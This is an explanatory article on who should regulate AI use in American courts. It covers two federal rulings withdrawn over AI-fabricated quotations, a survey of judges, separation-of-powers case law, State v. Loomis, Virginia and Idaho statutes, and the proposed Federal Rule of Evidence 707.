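# Who should set the rules for AI use inside courts

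## AI in courts and the bodies that could regulate it

Lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft briefs, parties offer its output as evidence, judges' assistants use it to search case law, and court offices use it to transcribe recordings of hearings. Individual judges, whole courts, legislatures and executive bodies have issued rules for these practices. The US Constitution does not explicitly assign the subject to any of them. In the United States, the question of who should decide became more urgent in the summer of 2025, when two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained invented material.

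### Two withdrawn rulings

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal trial court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. Three weeks later a lawyer for the company wrote to him about errors in the opinion, but did not ask him to reconsider the outcome, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Grassley (2025), writing as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Neals for an explanation and listed the errors the lawyer had found. Neals had quoted the defendants as making two statements that do not appear in the sources he cited. He had also attributed other quotations to court decisions that do not contain them, and had reported that judges denied motions to dismiss that they had granted.

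Neals took the opinion off the docket, the public record of a case, the day after the letter arrived. He issued a new opinion on August 19 with the same result. In his reply, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and that an early draft had reached the docket without the usual review. His chambers (a judge's office and staff) already banned generative AI, but he had announced the ban only orally. He has since put it in writing for all law clerks and interns and added to his review steps. Grassley had also complained that the August opinion did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals answered by quoting a footnote in it, which discloses that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but does not mention false quotations or ChatGPT.

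On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists the errors in his order. Wingate named eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. He quoted four phrases that are not in the law, including "critical race theory", and relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate substituted a corrected order, removed the original from public view and later refused to restore it, calling the mistakes "clerical" and adding, "No further explanation is warranted" (quoted in Grassley, 2025).

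In October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public information from the docket, and that someone had posted an unreviewed draft by mistake. A second law clerk now checks every draft before it reaches him, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case.

That account fits the original order better than the corrected version, which still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. A lapse in reviewing one early draft does not explain an invented case in the correction. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that the news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, threw out the longer-lasting injunction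 that Wingate later issued against the law and sent the case to another judge. It did not sanction Wingate or decide whether the law is constitutional.

In both cases the errors came out because the opposing lawyers checked the judge's work. Grassley said in a Senate speech, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, that a poor litigant, or one without a lawyer, might never have found them. Nobody therefore knows how many similar rulings remain uncorrected.

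### Four uses of AI in courts

Both rulings went wrong during research and drafting in chambers. AI also enters courts through parties' filings, evidence and court administration. The people who could do harm, and those who could prevent it, are different for each of these uses.

The most visible problems have been in court filings. In another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge ordered a lawyer to explain under oath how a brief came to cite nonexistent authorities. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California attorney from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs over fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a case in which lawyers on both sides had relied on AI. People who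 file such material have most often used chatbots, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

AI output can also be evidence that a court must decide whether to believe. A party can present a deepfake, a fabricated recording or image, as genuine, or dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. A court may also receive a prediction made by software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, although the defendant could not examine how the program calculated it. The court reasoned partly that the score was only one factor among several. In *AI in the Courts* (2024), an interview in the journal *Judicature*, the retired federal judge Paul Grimm and the computer scientist Maura Grossman objected that a judge cannot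 know how much weight a score deserves if nobody has been able to test it. The law professor Cary Coglianese thought the ruling was correct under existing law. He pointed out that COMPAS was not a machine-learning system and that its method was secret because the vendor claimed to own it, a claim that a court could have negotiated away when buying the software.

Administrative uses of AI include transcription, sorting incoming cases, and help desks for the public. The Arizona Supreme Court, for example, has used two AI-generated presenters since 2025 to summarise its rulings in videos. These uses draw little attention, partly because they seem remote from deciding cases.

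### What federal judges report

The best figures on AI use in chambers come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They drew a random sample of 502 judges from a list of 1,738 serving federal judges, taking the same share of each type of judge (bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals). They emailed the sample a short questionnaire in December 2025 and received 112 answers.

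Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Two judges said they used AI to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions. One respondent's law clerk finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI version were fake.

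The survey's 22.3% response rate limits what anyone can infer from it. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, but this covers only random sampling error and assumes that the 112 judges who replied resemble the 390 who did not. Of those who replied, 69 had used an AI tool. If none of the other judges had, the share among all 502 would be 14%; if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the bias could run in either direction. Judges who like the technology may have been more willing to reply, while others may have kept quiet about their use, six weeks after Neals and Wingate had written their letters of explanation. The survey therefore does not establish the claim in the headline of Thomsen (2026), *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. It does establish that dozens of federal judges had used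 these tools by the end of 2025, so a rule that assumed they do not would be out of date. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey establishes almost nothing about them.

The answers about chambers policy are more relevant to who should write the rules, because they show how much practice varies when each judge decides alone. A third of respondents permitted their staff to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without banning it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Neals's ban also has critics. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) cites judges and law professors who think courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

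### Separation of powers and judicial independence

The separation of powers divides government among a legislature that makes law, an executive that carries it out and courts that decide cases, each limited by the others. The first three articles of the US Constitution give legislative power to Congress, executive power to the President and judicial power to the federal courts. The Constitution does not spell out how far one branch may reach into another's work, and lawyers interpret this omission in two ways.

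On the strict reading of the separation of powers, which lawyers call formalism, each function belongs to one branch. A court classifies an act as lawmaking, execution or judging, then asks whether the right branch performed it. If not, the act is void, however useful. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), when it struck down a provision that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision allowing a particular immigrant to stay in the country. The majority held that cancelling the decision was lawmaking, which requires passage by both houses and presentation to the President.

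The functional reading of the separation of powers allows the branches to overlap unless one prevents another from doing its work. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a commission, housed in the judicial branch and with judges among its members, that wrote binding sentencing rules for federal courts. The majority saw no sign that the arrangement kept the courts from doing their work. Justice Antonin Scalia, the lone dissenter, took the stricter view that the commission was making law, which only Congress may do.

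Suppose Congress required every federal judge to disclose in each opinion whether anyone had used generative AI to draft it. A strict reader would ask whether the wording of an opinion is court procedure, on which Congress has long legislated, or part of deciding the case. A functional reader would ask how much the requirement interferes with judges' work, and adding one sentence to each opinion interferes very little. A statute forbidding judges to use any software containing AI would be harder to defend. Neals and Wingate both mention that their citation-checking tools contain AI, and Neals adds that it is unavoidable in common research tools.

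Judges also have the protection of independence, which takes two forms. Decisional independence is a judge's freedom to decide a case without direction or reprisal from anyone, including other judges, except through appeal. The Fifth Circuit did not infringe it by overturning Wingate's injunction, because the case was on appeal. The chief judge of his district, or a senator, would have infringed it by telling him beforehand how to rule on House Bill 1193, even if the advice was sound.

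Institutional independence is the court system's control over its own administration, money and technology. Until 1939, the Department of Justice handled the federal courts' budgets, even though it appears in those courts more than any other litigant. Congress then moved the work to the Administrative Office, an agency inside the judicial branch. The same concern would arise today if an executive department ran the drafting software in judges' chambers, because the department could see which arguments a judge had tried out before ruling against it.

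### Who could write a rule

Five kinds of body could regulate AI in an American court, and their rules differ in form and reach.

| Body | Form of the rule | Whom it reaches | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | Standing order (requirements for all cases before that judge) or chambers policy | Parties in that judge's cases; the judge's own staff | Judge Cronan in New York requires lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they checked the filing |
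| One court | Local rule, adopted after public notice | Everyone with a case in that court | Wingate's district had no such rule on litigants' use of AI in October 2025 |
| Supreme court or judicial council (a body, usually mostly of judges, that governs a court system) | Rules of procedure or evidence; policies for the whole system | All courts in the system | The Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy, in force since January 2025 |
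| Legislature | Statute | Courts, parties and software companies, within constitutional limits | Grassley warned that Congress would step in if the judiciary did not fix the problem |
| Executive agency | Regulations, purchasing terms, instructions to staff | Its own lawyers, police and laboratories; companies it regulates | A police department could set terms for AI-written reports that later become evidence |

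The Judicial Conference, a body of senior judges that makes national policy, and the Administrative Office operate above the level of individual federal courts. The Administrative Office issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025, and Neals describes his written ban as a stopgap until formal national policies are in place.

A single judge has a good claim to regulate AI use in filings. The magistrate judge in Mississippi needed no AI rule to demand a sworn explanation, because courts have inherent authority to deal with misconduct in their proceedings. They hold this power without any statute because they could not work without it. But if each judge sets separate rules, a lawyer with cases before ten judges may have to follow ten different rules, which is a reason to prefer one rule for the whole court.

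One judge's standing order is a poor way to set rules for evidence, because the test for a suspected deepfake should not depend on which judge a party draws. Evidence also involves people outside the courts. In *Loomis*, the judge received the risk score in a report from the state's corrections department, an executive agency. Grimm and Grossman would let the defendant examine the program under an order protecting the vendor's secrets, which a judge can grant in a single case. Coglianese would secure openness in advance by contract, which is up to whoever buys the software. A legislature could settle the matter for everyone by limiting what vendors may keep secret in criminal cases.

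Rules for AI use in chambers affect judicial decisions most directly, so judges have the strongest case for writing them. Whether each judge should write them alone is more doubtful. Neals's intern broke an existing ban, and some judges in the survey did not know whether their staff used AI. A single policy for the whole judiciary, with training and approved tools, would address these problems better than 1,738 separate policies, though it would limit each judge's choice of how to work.

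Legislatures and executive agencies have their strongest claim to regulate AI in court administration, because buying a help-desk chatbot resembles any other public purchase and the legislature supplies the money. Transcription is harder to classify. Appeals courts rely on the written trial record, so a software error in the transcript can persist through every appeal, and judges have good reason to insist on setting the accuracy standard themselves.

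## Judicial power: what only a judge may decide

A legislature could overrule judges on how accurate transcripts must be, but judges' control over the outcome of a case is much firmer. Judicial power is the authority to decide a case finally by applying law to facts, and Article III of the US Constitution gives it only to the federal courts. The Supreme Court has defined this protection mainly in cases about laws that Congress aimed at particular lawsuits. None of those cases involved software, but they supply the tests for any statute that tells judges whether or how to use AI.

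### What Congress may not do to a case

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Klein* was a dispute over the proceeds of abandoned cotton. V. F. Wilson, a southerner who had guaranteed the bonds of Confederate officials, abandoned his cotton to Treasury agents during the Civil War, and they sold it. Owners could claim the proceeds if they had never aided the rebellion. Wilson had aided it, but he later took a loyalty oath in return for a pardon from President Lincoln. After Wilson died, Klein, the administrator of his estate, won $125,300 in the Court of Claims, and the government appealed. In April 1870 the Supreme Court held in a similar case that a pardoned owner counted as loyal. Congress responded in July, while Klein's case was still pending, by declaring that a pardon could not serve as proof of loyalty, that accepting one without protest proved disloyalty, and that courts must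 dismiss any claim that depended on one.

In January 1872 (lawyers often date the case 1871), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply the new law, which would have made judges give a pardon the opposite of the effect they believed it had and let the government, a party to the case, decide it in its own favour. The Court contrasted this with an earlier dispute in which judges had found a bridge unlawful, Congress had legalised it, and the judges had then applied their ordinary rules to the new situation. But the Court also objected that Congress was weakening the President's power to pardon, which no statute can limit. *Klein* has been difficult to apply ever since, because that objection might have been enough on its own to decide the case.

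The U.S. Supreme Court's *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm, Inc.* (1995) concerned lawsuits that had already ended. Investors sued in 1987 over alleged fraud in a stock sale. In June 1991 the Supreme Court set a short national deadline for such suits, and in August a trial judge dismissed the investors' suit as too late. They did not appeal, so the judgment became final. That December Congress passed a law allowing plaintiffs in their position to revive their suits.

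Seven justices agreed that Congress could not do this. Justice Scalia, writing for six of them, defined judicial power as the power "not merely to rule on cases, but to decide them", subject to review only by higher courts. He relied on the history of colonial and revolutionary legislatures, which had often set aside judgments and ordered new trials. In 1786 a Vermont council complained that litigants went through several expensive trials only for the assembly to reverse the result as it pleased. Congress may therefore change the law while an appeal is pending, and the appeals court must apply the change even if it reverses the outcome, but Congress cannot change the outcome after the last appeal. Scalia also cited *Hayburn's Case* (1792) for the principle that Congress cannot let executive officials review judges' decisions.

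In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far Congress may go while a case is pending. More than 1,000 victims of terrorism and their relatives held unpaid judgments against Iran and wanted to collect about $1.75 billion in bonds held in New York for Iran's central bank, Bank Markazi. In 2012 Congress passed a statute that made those bonds available and identified them by the docket number of the victims' case. The judge still had to find that Iran owned the bonds and that nobody else had a constitutionally protected interest in them, but by then the bank had conceded Iran's ownership.

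Six justices upheld the statute. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that Congress had supplied a new legal standard, and that a court uses judicial power when it applies a new standard to undisputed facts. She wrote that a law declaring "Smith wins" in *Smith v. Jones* would be void because it would contain no new standard. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, answered that "Smith wins" is also a new law. He imagined a quarrel over a fence in which one neighbour persuades the legislature to make his only evidence conclusive, for that case alone. In his view, Congress had done the same to Bank Markazi by removing its defences one after another.

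Under these decisions, a legislature may change the law and the procedure, even for pending cases, but it may not dictate the result of a case or reopen a final judgment. Most AI legislation can easily stay within those limits. It is less clear whether a legislature may pass a law that leaves the judge something to decide but only one realistic answer. The Supreme Court upheld such a law in 2016, but the majority gave some weight to Congress's authority over foreign affairs, and a purely domestic law might not survive. Roberts himself conceded that the line between legislative and judicial power can be difficult to draw.

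### Inherent authority

Congress has much more control over courts' inherent authority than over the decision of a case.

In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a litigant who had exploited gaps in the written rules. G. Russell Chambers agreed to sell a Louisiana television station for $18 million and then changed his mind. The buyer gave notice on a Friday that it would sue on Monday. Over the weekend, Chambers and his lawyer moved the station's land into a trust run by Chambers's sister, and recorded the deeds early Monday, before the judge could forbid it. The lawyer did not mention the deeds when the judge telephoned him that morning. Years of delaying motions followed. The federal rule on sanctions covered only papers filed in court, and the relevant statute covered only lawyers, so the judge used his inherent authority to make Chambers pay $996,644.65, all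 of the buyer's litigation costs.

The Supreme Court upheld the sanction by five votes to four, but said that judges must use inherent authority with restraint and should ordinarily rely on the written rules where those are adequate. Congress can limit the inherent authority of the lower federal courts because it created them, though the justices will not lightly assume that it meant to.

The U.S. Supreme Court added detail to these limits in *Dietz v. Bouldin* (2016). A jury in a car-accident case awarded nothing, although both sides had agreed that the injured driver's medical costs were $10,136. The judge dismissed the jurors, noticed the error minutes later and called them back. The next day they awarded $15,000. The Court held that a judge may recall dismissed jurors in a civil case if nothing has tainted them in the meantime. Any use of inherent authority must be a reasonable response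 to a specific problem, and it cannot contradict a statute or a rule.

A judge can therefore use inherent authority to demand a sworn explanation, as happened in Mississippi, but not to admit AI evidence that a rule excludes. It is unclear how much of this authority Congress could take away. *Inherent Judicial Authority*, a Cardozo Law Review article, cites one scholar who calls the doctrine "pretty ill-defined" and another who found that the Supreme Court had offered "remarkably different interpretations" of Congress's control over it.

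### A ban on AI in writing opinions

If Congress forbade federal judges to use generative AI in writing opinions, *Klein* and *Plaut* would offer little ground for attacking the ban, because it would neither dictate who wins a case nor reopen old judgments. A challenger would do better to argue that the ban stops judges from doing their work, but that argument is still weak, because judges wrote opinions without generative AI until very recently.

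The penalty for breaking the ban could raise a bigger constitutional problem than the ban itself. If Congress made AI drafting a ground for appeal, higher courts would enforce the ban, and judicial power would stay with judges. If Congress let losing parties use the ban to reopen judgments that were already final when it passed, it would be doing what the Supreme Court held unconstitutional in *Plaut*. If it let the Department of Justice cancel offending rulings, it would violate the principle of *Hayburn's Case*.

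Virginia has a narrower law that governs decisions but not drafting. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), the judicial officer or other responsible person must make every decision about detention, prosecution, sentencing, parole and similar matters in criminal cases. The law forbids making any such decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". It covers any system that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, so it can include older risk scores as well as machine learning. It applies to prosecutors and parole officials as well as judges.

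The final text is weaker than earlier drafts. Pope reported in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* that the bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, wanted to prevent over-reliance on AI tools. As introduced, his bill would have required officials to document their reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting an AI recommendation. A February version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) instead prohibited any decision made "solely on the basis" of an AI recommendation. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, the governor's amendments added the words about a human decision-maker. The final act omits the sole-basis rule.

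The change gives defendants less to argue on appeal. Under the February version, a defendant could have argued that the judge had no reason for a sentence except the score. Under the act, a judge who reads the score, agrees with it and signs the order has been involved, and a defendant would find it hard to show that somebody else made the decision. The act also preserves only those challenges that the law already permits. But it interferes less with judges, because it does not tell them how much weight to give any piece of evidence. Although the Virginia constitution, not Article III, determines how far the legislature may go with the state's courts, the act would easily pass the federal tests.

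### A duty to disclose AI use in a ruling

A statute requiring judges to disclose AI use in their rulings would also pass *Klein* and *Plaut*, because judges would disclose it after deciding and the requirement would not determine who wins. The objection would be about privacy, and it would be stronger the more detail the statute required. One sentence stating that someone used AI to draft the ruling reveals little, but a duty to publish the judge's questions to the software would expose the judge's tentative thinking, much as publishing a law clerk's private memos would.

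Judges can disclose only the AI use they know about. If a statute had required Neals to state whether anyone used AI on the June opinion, he might have denied it in good faith and been wrong, because he had already banned it. A useful disclosure rule would therefore have to require judges to ask their staff. Drafters in California considered a requirement that covered everyone who researched or drafted a ruling, but an Assembly committee removed it in 2026 and told the courts' own policy body to revisit its standard.

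### A duty to consult a risk score

A legislature might also order judges to consult a risk score before setting bail or passing sentence. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that several states required judges to receive risk assessments at sentencing, while others only allowed their use. Requiring a judge to read a document changes procedure but leaves the decision to the judge, so it is permitted.

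A binding score is harder to classify. Suppose a statute required judges to deny bail to anyone who scores eight or more out of ten. Its defenders could call it a general rule that supplies a new legal standard, which is what the majority asked for in *Bank Markazi*. Legislatures also fix punishments in advance, for example with minimum sentences. Opponents could reply with *Klein*, where Congress ordered judges to treat one piece of evidence as conclusive whatever they thought of it. They could add that the state is a party to every criminal case, and that one of its agencies may have chosen the software.

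The opponents have the better argument, because a score is unlike a previous conviction or the other facts to which statutes usually attach fixed consequences. A judge can check whether a conviction exists. The retired judge Brian MacKenzie (2026) points out in *Five Guardrails Every Court Needs for AI* that vendors sometimes change their systems without notice. If a score were binding, an update could therefore change who stays in jail without a legislative vote or a judge's decision. None of the federal cases settles the point, and a defendant would probably rely first on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Eric Loomis made that argument in Wisconsin, though the score in his case did not bind the judge.

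### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) arose from a drive-by shooting. Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included an assessment by COMPAS, which uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risks of pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

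COMPAS estimates how people with a similar history behave, not what one individual will do. The sentencing report warned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison, but the prosecutor still cited them as a reason for the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge imposed consecutive sentences totalling eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

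Loomis argued that using the score violated due process in three ways. He could not check its accuracy because the vendor kept the method secret, the score described a group rather than him, and it took his sex into account. His expert, David Thompson, testified that a judge would not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge replied that he had used the score only to confirm his other findings and would have passed the same sentence without it.

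The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without dissent but set conditions on future use of risk scores. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. Nor may a score be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The state must also attach warnings to the scores it gives judges. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, these must cover the secrecy of the method and the lack of validation in Wisconsin. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* also quotes the court's remark that several studies "raise concerns" about how the risk factors correlate with race.

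The court set these conditions without any statute on algorithms, which is the best evidence in the case for leaving such tools to judges. But the conditions are weak. A warning that the method is secret does not help a judge decide how much to trust the result. The rule against determinative use depends on the sentencing judge's own account of how he reached the sentence, and neither Loomis nor the justices could test his assurance that it would have been the same without the score. The judge had also counted the score among his reasons for refusing probation, which is very close to using it to decide on prison. The justices accepted this because he had also given independent reasons.

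### Idaho's transparency act

Three years later, Idaho's legislature addressed the secrecy that Wisconsin's court had left in place. The Idaho Statutes' *Pretrial risk assessment tools* requires the records used to build and validate such a tool to be open to public inspection and testing. A party to a criminal case in which a court has considered the tool may review all the data and calculations behind the defendant's score. The tool's builders and users cannot withhold its records from the parties as trade secrets.

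Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, first proposed banning biased tools too, according to Public News Service's *Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials* (2019), but the law Idaho enacted requires only transparency in pretrial risk assessments. The bill passed its final House vote 60 to 0, according to the Idaho Legislature's *H0118*, and took effect on July 1, 2019. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) describes it as the first state law of its kind.

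The act is a model of what a legislature can do without touching judicial power. It changes what vendors may keep secret and what parties may see, but lets the judge decide how much weight to give the score. MacKenzie urges every state to copy it. The act covers only tools that estimate risk for bail and release before trial, though MacKenzie describes it as covering tools used in decisions about liberty. It would not help a defendant who, like Loomis, faced a score at sentencing.

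### Whether a judge may delegate to software

The principle that keeps legislatures from deciding cases also bars judges from giving away their power to decide them. If the two judges in the federal survey who reported using AI to make decisions adopted its answers without thinking them through, they violated that principle.

The argument starts with the Constitution, which entrusts judicial power to judges. Federal judges have life tenure and protected salaries so that they can rule without fear of the other branches. A software company has no such protection from a government that buys its products, and a program, unlike a judge, cannot be impeached. State law can add a further reason. Wisconsin's courts treat a criminal sentence as an error if it lacks an "explained judicial reasoning process," and a judge who merely copies a program's output has no reasoning to explain. MacKenzie adds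 that repeated exposure to machine recommendations makes judges defer to them, a tendency called automation bias.

He also argues that AI cannot assess credibility or evaluate remorse. This argument is weaker because it depends on what software can do at a given time. The argument from authority does not depend on ability, since a law professor may understand a case better than the judge and still have no power to decide it.

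The main objection is that judges already rely on other people's work. Law clerks draft opinions, and nobody thinks the clerk has decided the case. But the judge is supposed to read the draft, test it and adopt it as their own decision, and a judge who did the same with AI output would still be judging. It is hard to say how much review is enough. Private arbitration avoids part of the problem because an arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, and parties in court have made no such agreement. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, but only if both sides opt in, and a human arbitrator must authorise each outcome.

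### What a litigant can do

A litigant who suspects that software decided a case has few ways to find out. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification* describes *Phillips v. Parlade*, a federal lawsuit in Nevada whose plaintiff alleged that a state judge had let AI decide his case with no human deliberation. On August 12, 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit and barred the plaintiff from filing it again. Judicial immunity protects judges from lawsuits over their judicial acts, and she reasoned that it applied because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function. She therefore did not need to decide whether the judge had used AI.

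The outcome may well have been fair. The lawyer Michael Berman reviewed the order and found no sign in its account of the complaint that the plaintiff had facts to support the allegation. Without immunity, any losing party could sue the judge on a suspicion. But the same reasoning would apply to a plaintiff with proof, because immunity depends on the kind of act, not on how the judge performed it. The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote that if the allegation were true, the remedy would be an appeal or judicial discipline.

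Neither discipline nor appeal fills the gap completely. Discipline can punish the judge, but it does not by itself change the ruling. An appeals court can correct a ruling that misstates the law or invents a case, whoever wrote it. But if the software got the law right and the result was reasonable, the appeal would probably fail, and the party would never have had the human decision that the Constitution guarantees. The record on appeal would not normally show how the judge reached the decision. Of the three statutes tested above, only the one requiring disclosure would give that party any evidence to start from.

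## Federal rulemaking power and the proposed rule on AI evidence

Rulemaking power is the authority to write general rules of procedure and evidence for future cases, such as a rule requiring judges to disclose their use of AI. Congress and the federal courts share this power, which is separate from the power to decide cases. Congress may write the rules itself, but since 1934 it has left most of the drafting to judges and kept the right to reject their rules. The AI rule that judges have advanced furthest is proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which covers evidence produced by software. They began studying the subject in 2023, and on the usual calendar no such rule can take effect before December 2029.

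### Why Congress and the courts share the power

In *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), creditors tried to collect on a judgment they had won in a federal court in Kentucky. Kentucky law required them either to accept notes issued by Kentucky banks or to let the debtor delay payment for two years. The Supreme Court held that the state law did not bind the federal court, because Congress controls federal procedure and had authorised federal judges to adjust it. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Congress must settle important subjects itself but may let others "fill up the details" on lesser ones. He conceded that nobody had drawn an exact line between the two.

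The Rules Enabling Act of 1934 relies on that permission. In its present form, it lets the Supreme Court write rules of procedure and evidence for the lower federal courts, as long as the rules do not "abridge, enlarge or modify any substantive right". A substantive right is one that people have outside the courtroom, such as a right to compensation for an injury.

The Court applied that limit in *Sibbach v. Wilson & Co.* (1941). Sibbach sued in Illinois over injuries she suffered in Indiana, and the judge ordered her to undergo a medical examination under one of the new rules. She refused, and he jailed her for contempt. The Supreme Court found that the rules did not allow jail for this refusal, but by five votes to four it upheld the examination rule because the rule "really regulates procedure". The majority added that Congress had not rejected the rules when it had the chance. Justice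 Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, called it an "appeal to unreality" to infer approval from Congress's silence.

A rule about which AI evidence a jury may hear would easily pass the *Sibbach* test, but a rule making software companies pay for errors in that evidence would fail it. A national rule modelled on Idaho's transparency act would be a harder case to decide, because a trade secret is a form of property.

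Congress's delegation of rulemaking power to the Supreme Court has strong legal support. When the Court upheld the U.S. Sentencing Commission in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), it cited the long history of court-written rules as proof that judges may do some work besides deciding cases, if that work is close to the courts' own mission. Justice Scalia objected that the commission was making law without deciding any cases, but that objection does not apply to the Supreme Court, which decides cases.

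### How a national rule is made

The Judicial Conference has five advisory committees, for appellate, bankruptcy, civil, criminal and evidence rules. The evidence committee includes judges, practising lawyers and a representative of the Justice Department, and a law professor drafts for it. Proposed evidence rules start there. If the committee supports a draft, it asks the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, known as the Standing Committee, for permission to publish it for about six months of public comment. The advisory committee then reads the comments and votes again. If it approves the draft, the text goes to the Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court in turn.

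The Supreme Court must send a rule to Congress by May 1, and the rule takes effect no earlier than December 1 of the same year. Congress does not have to approve the rule, but it must pass a law to stop it, because under *Chadha* one house cannot cancel a rule alone. Once in force, a rule overrides earlier statutes that conflict with it, though Congress can override the rule with a later statute.

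The table compares Rule 707 with an ordinary amendment to Rule 801, which lets juries treat a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as proof of what happened.

| Stage | Rule 801 (earlier statements) | Rule 707 (AI evidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | August 2024 to February 2025 | August 15, 2025 to February 16, 2026 |
| Advisory committee's vote after comment | May 2, 2025: 8 to 1 in favour | May 7, 2026: no recommendation |
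| Judicial Conference | September 2025 | Not reached |
| Supreme Court sends it to Congress | April 8, 2026 | Not reached |
| Earliest effective date | December 1, 2026 | December 1, 2029, if a new text goes out for comment in August 2027 |

The Rule 801 amendment drew eight comments, most of them favourable, but still needed 19 months after the committee's final vote to take effect. Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent it to Congress with a letter that lists the papers from each earlier stage.

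A proposed rule can still run into trouble after the committee recommends it. The committee published a change to Rule 609, on using a defendant's past convictions, together with Rule 707. In May 2026 it recommended final approval of the Rule 609 change by 7 votes to 2, with the Justice Department in favour. Then the Judicial Conference's senior executive arm intervened and the department withdrew its support, according to Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag*.

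### Privileges, and the rules Congress rewrote

Judges cannot adopt a formal rule on evidentiary privilege, the right to keep certain communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of evidence, without Congress. The reason goes back to early 1973, when the Supreme Court sent Congress the first Federal Rules of Evidence, with detailed rules on privileges that included one for government secrets. The Watergate scandal was unfolding, and Congress did not want these privileges to take effect just because it had not acted. It passed a law requiring its express approval before the rules could take effect, then spent almost two years rewriting them. The version it enacted in January 1975 dropped the detailed privileges and left judges to develop the subject case by case.

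Under the Rules Enabling Act, a rule that creates, abolishes or modifies a privilege now has no force unless Congress enacts it. The committee could draft a rule making a litigant's conversations with a chatbot as confidential as those with a lawyer, but only Congress could adopt it. In the same way, the committee drafted Rule 502, which covers when disclosing a document gives up its privilege, and Congress enacted it in 2008.

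### The gap Rule 707 would close

Suppose a police technician runs a robber's photograph through a facial recognition program, and the program returns the defendant's name. If an expert testified that the faces matched, Rule 702 would require the prosecutor to show that, more likely than not, the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

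The prosecutor might instead call the technician, who knows nothing about how the program works and offers no opinion. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to the printout. The rule against hearsay, which keeps out many statements made outside court, may not apply either, because it is designed to protect the right to question the speaker, and nobody can question a program. A written certificate can establish that the printout is authentic, but not that it is reliable. So the match could reach the jury without anyone vouching for the program.

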